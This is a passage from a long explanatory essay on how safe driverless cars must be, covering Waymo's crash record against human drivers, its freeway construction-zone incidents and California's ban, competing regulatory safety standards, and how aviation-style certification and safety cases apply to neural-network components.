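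IIHS's 81% and Waymo's 82% are close, even though one analysis removed minor crashes from Waymo's record and the other can add missing crashes to the human record. This agreement is good evidence that the result does not come from a single statistical choice. But the two figures share some inputs. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so IIHS used the mileage Waymo chose to release, and the crash reports also came from the companies.

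Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. The federal data for 2021 to 2024 contain no fatal crash involving a Level 4 car. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would be expected to have about six over 270 million.

A count of fatal crashes also needs care, because it can include crashes that the driverless car did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. By contrast, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Teoh and colleagues, that death and a later crash, in which a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian, were enough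 to shut down both companies' programmes.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired, looking at a phone or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a car "safe", but they consider it a legitimate benchmark because it reflects how people actually drive. The right benchmark depends on whom the car replaces. The average is about right for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to give up her own car should compare Waymo with herself, and she would be safer driving if she crashes less than about a third as often as the average person.

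Some of Waymo's advantage may come from the car rather than its driving software. Waymo's vehicles are newer than most on the road, and a new car with good brakes and automatic emergency braking would crash less often with a person at the wheel too. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with new cars that people drive is a fairer test. Di Lillo and colleagues did this in 2024, in a study that Waymo published, using liability insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. Teoh and colleagues count it among the studies whose results agree with theirs, though they note that insurance data are not widely available.

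Waymo's cars also drove on slower roads. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Even excluding freeways, about 20% of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo's driverless cars had none. The researchers had no mileage broken down by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this difference. Leaving out every human crash on those faster roads or on roads with unknown limits, while still counting all the human miles, greatly understates the human crash rate. The result is still 2.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 44% lower than that. This calculation is less useful for comparing injuries, because slower crashes hurt fewer people.

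Empty cars also bias the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody inside who could be hurt. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers in the Waymo. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, the number with a known or possible injury would rise from 21 to about 29. Waymo's rate for such crashes would then be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

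An empty robotaxi has no passengers who could be hurt in a crash, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this can benefit the public. They add that the benefit shrinks or disappears if robotaxis increase traffic. A robotaxi driving empty to its next passenger adds miles that a private car would not have driven.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling the cars autonomous. He told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes", meaning the remote staff who help when a car has difficulty. The staff's role is hard to study because the federal data put remote driving and remote advice in one category. This hardly matters to a passenger, who relies on both the car and the staff, because the crash record measures the two together. It matters more when the company grows, because a fleet ten times as large requires either many more staff or software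 that needs help less often, and the old record shows only how safe the cars were with the support they had.

The 68% figure applies only to Waymo. The 159 crashes in the IIHS study included 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but neither company published enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate. Ten crashes would be a bad record over one million miles and a very good one over ten million. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Zoox and Tesla both claim their technology is safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin. Outsiders cannot test such safety claims without mileage data. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo may not be typical of the industry.

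The federal crash records have other gaps besides mileage. Companies black out parts of the crash descriptions, and sometimes the whole description. The records show whether automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before a crash, but not whether it was on at impact. Their injury categories don't match the ones police use. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

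Reimer's other concern is that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The best reply is that the cars' advantage over human drivers has lasted through many changes. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, and in 2024 Waymo's researchers found a rate 55% below. That is some reason to trust how the company develops its software. But each result describes the roads the cars were already using, and in November 2025 Waymo began offering passengers trips on California's freeways.

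### The closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve its awareness of planned closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding another hazard, or both. A car could detect everything correctly and still make the wrong choice, for example by swerving through a line of cones to avoid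 a nearby truck.

Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. Sataua reports that passengers' freeway trips returned gradually from late July. In August, Waymo expanded its California service area, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

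Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car came upon California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes how the car tried to pass them on the shoulder and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

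On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit, barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It pointed out that the incidents in closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries.

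Two more recalls followed on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from its view, and Waymo had already finished the software update for this problem on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

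### A low average with a dangerous defect

Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with California's order. An overall crash rate is an average across all kinds of driving, weighted by miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past a closed freeway lane, and the car is a hundred times as likely to crash there as anywhere else. Its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%. Of about 350 crashes in 270 million miles, three or four would happen near closed lanes. That is too few to notice in the total, even though the construction workers there would face serious danger.

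The real incidents were even harder to see in the crash statistics because none of them caused a crash. They were hazards in Leveson's sense, and regulators who relied on the crash rate would not see the problem until somebody was hit. By the same method that turns fatality-free miles into a maximum death rate, eleven entries without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 24% per entry.

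The fault also affected many cars at once. A person may misread a line of cones that the next driver reads correctly, although badly placed cones can mislead several people. Every Waymo in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car misreads a layout, those behind it are likely to do the same, and seven entered closed lanes in one day. One update can reach every car, which should make the fault easier to fix, but in this case the incidents continued after every car was updated. The update may have made them rarer, but judging that would require knowing how many construction zones the cars passed before and after it.

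Crash records also leave out illegal passes of stopped school buses, as they do entries into closed lanes, when no collision results. By November 2025 the Austin school district had documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and it asked the company to stop driving at the times when children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka (2025), a NHTSA official, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply. The next month, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its cars would stop for a bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it.

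Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt could still oppose California's order. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may drive themselves or hire a human driver, and human drivers also enter construction zones and crash on freeways. Whether the order prevents injuries depends on how often Waymo's cars crash per freeway mile and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The IIHS study left out freeways, so it doesn't give Waymo's crash rate there. Police crash records don't show how often human drivers enter closed lanes, because most of them do so without crashing.

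California's case for the order does not depend on those figures. The department had identified a particular danger, Waymo had said it had fixed the problem, and the cars kept doing the same thing. Those at greatest risk were road workers, who gain nothing from a passenger's quicker trip and cannot choose which cars drive past them. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, which another hundred million safe miles on city streets would not show.

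## How safe is safe enough

Even if a regulator accepted that Waymo's cars crash about a third as often as human drivers, it would still have to decide whether that is good enough. Crash data measure a risk, but whether people should have to accept it is a moral and political choice, and engineering definitions leave room for that choice. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares this with UL 4600, a newer standard for driverless vehicles, which lets the people who write a vehicle's safety case decide what "safe" means.

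### Four candidate standards

The least demanding standard is positive risk balance, which requires only that automated cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. It comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister. The commission treated this standard as a minimum for licensing the cars. It also wanted the technology to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and it ruled out offsetting one victim against another. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry usually focuses on risk balance and leaves out the commission's other conditions.

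Britain compares self-driving cars with good drivers instead of average ones. The *Statement of safety principles* section of its Automated Vehicles Act (2024) requires the government to aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". If drunk, tired and distracted drivers caused half of all road deaths while driving a tenth of the miles, everyone else would cause deaths at 56% of the average rate per mile, and a self-driving car would have to be 44% safer than average to match them.

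The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met one, and because crash statistics arrive after the decision to authorize the car. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is less certain for a learned system than for a person, because a detector can handle every hazard in a driving test and still miss something no human examiner would think to include.

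A different approach, long used in British safety law, is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case over a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Under this standard, a car ten times safer than human drivers would still fail if it lacked a cheap sensor that would have prevented further deaths. But a much more dangerous car might pass if nobody knew an affordable way to improve it, so regulators often combine the test with an upper limit on risk.

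The most demanding proposal comes from people whose relatives died or suffered serious injuries in crashes. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*, a framework the American group published in June 2026, contains what it calls the Gain and Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, a company would have to show a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, averaged over the operational design domains in which its cars may drive. The cars must also be no worse than human drivers in any one of those domains. If a share wᵢ of the miles falls in domain i, where human drivers cause harm at a rate hᵢ and the cars at a rate aᵢ, the natural reading of the rule is

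Gain: Σ wᵢaᵢ ≤ (1/10) Σ wᵢhᵢ

Guard: aᵢ ≤ hᵢ in every domain i

Positive risk balance would need only Σ wᵢaᵢ < Σ wᵢhᵢ.

| Standard | Point of comparison | What the car must do | Protection against a higher risk for some people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human driving overall | Cause less harm in total | None in the balance itself |
| Careful and competent driver | Unimpaired, attentive drivers | Be at least as safe | British draft rules out a "disproportionate" increase for any group |
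| As far as reasonably practicable | The next available precaution | Include it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Indirect, through precautions against each hazard |
| Gain and Guard | Human driving in the same domains | Cause a tenth of the harm on average | No domain may be worse than under human drivers |

Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, reviews it in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). He argues that the Gain requirement is realistic because Waymo already meets it. If Waymo's own figures are right, it does so for serious injuries, with 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers, but not for the other measures in the rule. A tenfold reduction would be 90%, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 68% fewer reportable crashes, which makes it about 5.6 times and three times as safe as human drivers on those measures.

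Miller worries most about the Guard requirement, because deaths are too rare to compare domain by domain. The test requires 275 million miles without a death, so repeating it in each of eight domains would take 2.2 billion miles. If the regulator acts on fewer miles, one unlucky crash in a small domain could disqualify a good system. Miller would instead judge each domain on injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal manoeuvres, and have states agree in advance on the domains and the minimum amount of data.

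### The argument that delay kills

The most common objection to a high standard is that people will die while the cars try to reach it. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people, more than 36,000 a year in the United States.
2. When an automated car that is safer than the average driver goes on sale, it replaces driving that would have killed more people.
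3. Cars improve faster the more they drive, so an early release also makes later cars safer.
4. Deaths caused and deaths prevented count equally, whoever dies and however it happens.
5. Releasing the cars does not get in the way of a better method of preventing the same deaths.

It follows that regulators should allow the cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver, and that more people will die if regulators wait for the cars to become even safer.

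*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, used 500 scenarios to compare a policy of allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after forty years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in thirty years, saving 580,000. Allowing cars when they were 10% safer saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over the long term, and in most scenarios over the short term.

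More recent advocates start from the cars' actual record. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that a double standard lets people die by slowing the adoption of safer machines. When a power cut left Waymo's cars stuck at dark junctions in San Francisco one day in December 2025, they hurt nobody, but about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, says in its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026) that the standard must be "progress, not perfection". Few critics demand perfection, though. The Gain requirement, for example, would still allow 3,600 deaths a year if automated cars took over all American driving.

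The argument is therefore most useful against a high but finite standard. Families for Safe Streets replies that regulators could proceed in stages, letting cars that are two or four times as safe as human drivers operate in supervised pilots. But if cars four times as safe could replace all human driving at once, they would save 27,000 lives a year, while cars ten times as safe would save 32,400. Limiting the first cars to pilots would give up most of that benefit to gain the last 5,400. In reality the replacement would take decades, so waiting would lose far fewer lives per year at first, but the objection to limiting these cars to pilots still has force.

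### Whether early release makes the cars better

RAND's result depends mostly on how fast the cars improve after release. Users of its model supply their own assumptions about the pace of improvement and adoption, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

Whether early release saves more lives depends on how much the cars improve afterward. For a simplified calculation, suppose there would be 37,000 deaths a year with human drivers alone, and automated cars' share of miles rises steadily to 80% over forty years and then stays there. If the cars remain only 10% safer than people, they save about 89,000 lives in fifty years. Cars that are 90% safer but arrive twenty years later, and take thirty years to reach the same share, save about 400,000 in the same fifty years. Early release saves more lives in RAND's example because those cars become 90% safer by 2035, five years before the delayed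 cars go on sale.

Self-driving cars are likely to improve somewhat with use, because a larger fleet drives on more kinds of road and in more kinds of weather, and its engineers find faults they would otherwise have missed. *The Enemy of Good* says that waiting might do little harm if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but calls this implausible.

Waymo's record makes it look more plausible than it did in 2017 that driverless cars can become much safer than human drivers before they are widely released. By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered only about 50 million miles, while Americans drive about three trillion a year, and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below the human rate. That reduction exceeds the 75% threshold in the RAND report, but it applies to injuries in a few cities, not deaths nationwide. Because Waymo's cars were already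 carrying passengers, its record supports a gradual release over a complete ban, but it doesn't show that companies should sell driverless cars to everyone when they are 10% safer.

More miles don't guarantee that a particular fault goes away. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software update. Releasing cars early can also slow progress. Nidhi Kalra, one of the RAND researchers, warned that a backlash after a single crash could stop the whole industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time and said he had no influence on the work. One crash did help to close Cruise, although the company had also failed to mention in a report to regulators that its car had dragged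 the pedestrian.

### When the total falls and one group's risk rises

A total death count doesn't show who dies. In an invented example, a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars replace all human driving without changing how far people travel. The cars are excellent in general but often fail to recognize road workers at night.

| Who dies | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
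| Everyone, by day | 600 | 40 |
| Road workers, at night | 15 | 30 |
| Everyone else, at night | 385 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

Deaths fall by 90%, but deaths of road workers at night double. The cars easily achieve a positive risk balance and, on deaths, exactly meet the Gain requirement. They also pass the Guard requirement if day and night are the two operating domains, since deaths at night fall from 400 to 60. The Guard requirement protects people in each domain as a whole, and road workers are a small part of theirs. The regulator could protect them by making roadworks at night a separate domain, so their protection depends on how it draws the boundaries. Miller reports that the framework also requires companies to show that their cars detect people equally well across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices. That test would help wheelchair users but might not help road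 workers.

The Guard requirement adds protection against deaths only in small domains. If total deaths fall to a tenth of their original number, no domain that accounted for more than a tenth of the original deaths can get worse, because its deaths alone would exceed the new total.

The German commission gives a reason to object to the risk the cars impose on the road workers. It accepts programming a car to minimize the number of victims if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows in advance who will be hurt, so everyone has reason to agree to this programming, much as people have reason to accept a vaccine that harms a few of those who take it. The road workers in the example know beforehand that the cars will make their nights more dangerous, so they don't have this reason to agree, even though the cars save lives elsewhere.

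The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Bill of Rights* would forbid the release because it bars any design that increases the risk of injury or death to construction workers, emergency crews, other motorists or vulnerable road users. In the example, that would prevent 15 extra deaths among workers but leave 915 other people to die. Those people also have a claim to protection, and many of them would be pedestrians or passengers with no more choice than the workers. If the cars had to be released everywhere or nowhere, refusing to release them would be very hard to justify.

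Usually there are other options. The region could keep the cars away from roadworks at night until their makers fixed the fault, and still save most of the 915. California's freeway order did something similar. Slotkin recounts an earlier case, in which the first airbags opened with enough force to kill children and small adults in slow crashes. Regulators kept airbags but let carmakers reduce the force, and most cars had the new designs by 1998. He uses the story to show that fear of new safety technology fades, but it also shows that somebody had to look at who was dying as well as at the total.

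Evidence that driverless cars shift risk onto particular groups is still thin. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which may explain the concentration. Human drivers don't spread risk evenly either, so a fair comparison would need the same breakdown for them.

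### Repeated faults and negligent acts

If a fault in one version of self-driving software has a one in ten chance of killing 100 people this year, the expected number of deaths is ten, the same as from ten unrelated mistakes by human drivers that each kill one person. Someone who counts only expected deaths should be indifferent between the two. But a hundred deaths from one cause can overwhelm hospitals and end public support for the technology, so a society has some reason to spend more on preventing them than on preventing the ten separate deaths.

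The San Francisco power cut showed that many cars can fail together without crashing. Slotkin says Waymo's cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing a junction with dead signals, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that evening. Slotkin regards the absence of crashes as a success that looked like a failure. That is fair for crashes, but cars blocking junctions during an earthquake could delay ambulances and fire engines, and any resulting deaths would not appear in the cars' crash record. Koopman and Widen raise the same concern about an earlier mass stranding, which the cars' operator blamed on a phone network overloaded by a concert.

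Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. One argument for raising the standard as a fleet grows is that a fault in a larger fleet affects more people before anyone notices it, although a single update can also fix the fault in every car.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average safety record does not excuse a negligent act. A driver who has been careful for thirty years and then runs a red light is still at fault for the person she hits. On the same grounds, they fault the Cruise car for moving off without first locating the woman it had struck. NHTSA similarly looks for a defect behind a pattern of incidents and has not historically weighed that defect against the vehicle's overall record. It obtained a recall of one driver-assistance system because the makers had programmed it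 to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

This is a strong argument about blame and repair, but a weaker one about whether to release the cars. A company can owe damages for a negligent crash and still run a service that saves lives. The German commission separates the two questions with an example about airbags. If an airbag inflates when it shouldn't and kills someone, that person has been wronged, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent such deaths. If a company knows about a fault and doesn't fix it, however, a good average safety record can't show that it did everything it reasonably could.

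### Other ways to save the same lives

An automated car prevents deaths only if it replaces more dangerous travel. Koopman and Widen point out that buses and trains are far safer than cars with human drivers, so a robotaxi that takes passengers from them can increase deaths even if it is a little safer than a human driver. Lost fares could also weaken public transport for everyone else. Extra travel can also increase deaths. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 15% further, deaths rise by about 3.5%.

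Some critics deny that the only choice is between driverless cars and the present death toll. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promoters present the technology as the only solution to road deaths. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) makes a similar objection and puts the money already committed to the cars at more than $100 billion. Safer streets are one alternative, and Slotkin himself supplies some of the best evidence for them. Oslo began a major street redesign in 2015, Helsinki lowered its speed limits over decades, and neither city had a pedestrian or cyclist death in 2019. Helsinki later went a year without any road deaths.

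These results show that cities can prevent many deaths without waiting for AI, but not that driverless cars stop them from doing so. Investors who paid for robotaxis would not necessarily have spent the money on pedestrian islands, and a city can lower its speed limits and license robotaxis in the same year. RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes a scenario for 2050 in which the United States has automated cars, slower roads and better trauma care. The objection would be much stronger with evidence that politicians postpone street redesign because they expect the cars to solve the problem.

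### How much safer people want the cars to be

In survey experiments, most people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving and human-driven cars. People tolerated the two equally only when the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

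Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to find out why people demand extreme and perhaps unrealistic levels of safety from self-driving cars. They concluded that people do so because they tend to think they drive better than average and because they distrust algorithms more than humans. Both biases proved hard to overcome. Slotkin gives the same two explanations and adds that when a machine makes an error, there often seems to be nobody to blame and perhaps forgive, as there is when a human does.

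British research has produced less extreme results. Participants in six public workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. The department also cites a DG Cities survey in which many respondents did not consider safety a priority, though a standard above careful and competent could still raise support significantly. People's answers about acceptable risk may therefore not predict whether they will ride in a robotaxi.

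The demand for a car much safer than the average driver is partly reasonable, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people are safer than average. If nine drivers in ten crash once in a given distance and the tenth crashes eleven times, the average is two, and 90% of drivers have half the average risk. Most people cannot be safer than the median driver, so surveys in which nearly everyone claims to be do reveal an illusion. But the safer majority would still be right to ask for more than a car that just beats the average.

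Another reason to want a margin is that nobody has yet measured how often these cars kill. Requiring them to look several times safer partly guards against the estimate being wrong. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, policy counsel to Families for Safe Streets, defends a high standard by pointing to aviation. He argues that commercial flying is up to a thousand times safer per passenger-mile than driving because governments demanded it, and he wants the standard for cars to rise eventually to a hundred times safer than people. Aviation shows that a society can insist on very low risk and get it. But early airlines did not have to compete with a way of travelling that was killing 36,000 Americans a year, so keeping planes on the ground led to fewer deaths than keeping a safer car off the road would.

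The people in these surveys mostly answer as possible passengers. Slotkin reports that people who have ridden in a driverless car are much more confident in them than people who haven't, and expects familiarity to close the gap. Some of the difference may arise because confident people are more willing to try one. Unlike passengers, road workers and pedestrians can't opt out if the cars don't meet their own standard.

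## What engineers ask for before certifying a learned component

A regulator who has decided how safe a machine must be still needs evidence that a particular machine meets the standard. When deaths are rare, a test record can't provide that evidence because it would take far too long to collect. Civil aviation regulators therefore ask for evidence of both how a system performed and how engineers built it: which hazards they identified, what they required each part to do, and how they checked that each part does it.

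Commercial aviation has a very good safety record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before having a fatal accident. Pilots, mechanics and air-traffic controllers are responsible for much of that record, so it doesn't show how much the rules for building software contributed.

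### From hazard to code to test

Certification begins with assessing the harm a failure could do. Regulators of large passenger aircraft sort failures by severity, and each class has its own maximum allowed rate and level of rigour for any software involved.

| Effect of the failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
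| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, both ways |
| Major: possible injuries, much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly heavier workload or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set share of the code |

The rates suit pumps and circuits, which wear out in ways engineers can measure. A program instead fails in situations that its programmers got wrong, and nobody can count those in advance. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the American body RTCA published in 2011, therefore attaches no failure rate to a program and requires more work on programs whose failure would be more dangerous. Makers have to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D.

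Suppose an alarm must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers first break this into requirements precise enough to program from, such as which altitude sensor to read, how often, and what to do if it stops sending data. A programmer writes the code, and a reviewer checks that every requirement has code and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Testers work out the correct results from the requirements, without consulting the code. At Level A, this alarm needs at least three tests: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up. Together they show that changing either condition alone can switch the alarm on or off.

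If the tests never run a line of code, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there. This backward check is one of the few ways to find behaviour that nobody asked for. It can't show that 500 feet was the right height, and a bad requirement can pass through the whole process, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The makers of a pedestrian detector can require it to report every pedestrian within 50 metres, but they have no full specification of a pedestrian to program from. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by passing requirements down from the whole system to its parts.

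With a learned component, engineers also lose the link between requirement and code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, explains that current certification assumes a design made by humans for humans, with source code that an auditor can trace to a function. A detector's source code is a short program that multiplies, adds and compares, and it would look the same if the network had been trained to recognize something else. Reviewers cannot tell which trained numbers serve a requirement and which serve none, so they cannot check backward from the code to the requirements.

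A handful of images will run practically every line of the program, so the detector could pass a statement-coverage test designed for conventional code while the testers learned almost nothing. They also cannot assume that the network treats similar images alike. The National Academies reproduce a picture of a school bus that a network called AlexNet classified correctly. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to see, AlexNet classified it as an ostrich.

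Distribution shift causes problems after certification. Engineers would like to certify a detector only for images that its training data cover. But the National Academies point out that coverage is hard to define, because images have so many pixels that each one is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

Their committee contrasts the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a common image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can achieve. It considers this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough because an error on one image doesn't necessarily cause a crash. A car takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and if its detector had an independent 5% chance of missing her in each, it would miss her in ten in a row about once in ten trillion times. But a detector that misses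 a woman in a wheelchair in one picture will probably miss her in the next, so the chances can't be multiplied this way. The committee's conclusion holds, though the raw figures overstate the gap.

### Arguing that one particular system is safe

If a standard checklist no longer fits, the makers can instead argue for their own system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A very small one, for an invented driverless shuttle on a university campus, might look like this:

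- Main claim: the shuttle is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian on its route, by day, at up to 15 mph.
- Argument: it can hit someone only if its detector misses her and its emergency brake also fails, or if it is driving in conditions its makers ruled out.
  - Claim 1: the detector misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians in the shuttle's path. Evidence: 3,000 staged approaches without a miss.
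  - Claim 2: a separate emergency brake stops the shuttle if the detector misses someone. Evidence: a mathematical proof about the brake's program, and tests on wet and dry ground.
  - Claim 3: the shuttle drives only on its route, by day, below 15 mph. Evidence: tests of its map, light sensor and speed limiter.

A reviewer can challenge any line of the safety argument. They might ask whether the 3,000 staged approaches included wheelchair users, or whether anyone has retrained the detector since. The argument also has a gap, because the shuttle can hit someone even when every part is working properly. If it needs nine metres to stop and a person steps out three metres ahead, it will hit them.

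Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical software, call such objections defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, which requires anyone writing a safety case to record each defeater and either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, thinks the safety case format is a mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people whose job is to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

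The Nimrod disaster supports her argument. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, not long after contractors had completed its safety case. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. A driverless-car company whose cars have driven a hundred million miles safely could easily make the same assumption.

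Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter and renaming them risk cases, to remind the people writing them of their purpose. Another remedy is to include defeaters, which are objections to the safety argument. But Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved, which is unsurprising when the people hoping for approval also write the objections. Leveson's alternative has the same weakness. The Therac-25's makers wrote a hazard analysis, but it left out programming errors. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval probably matters more than the format of the document.

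### AMLAS and the evidence for a trained model

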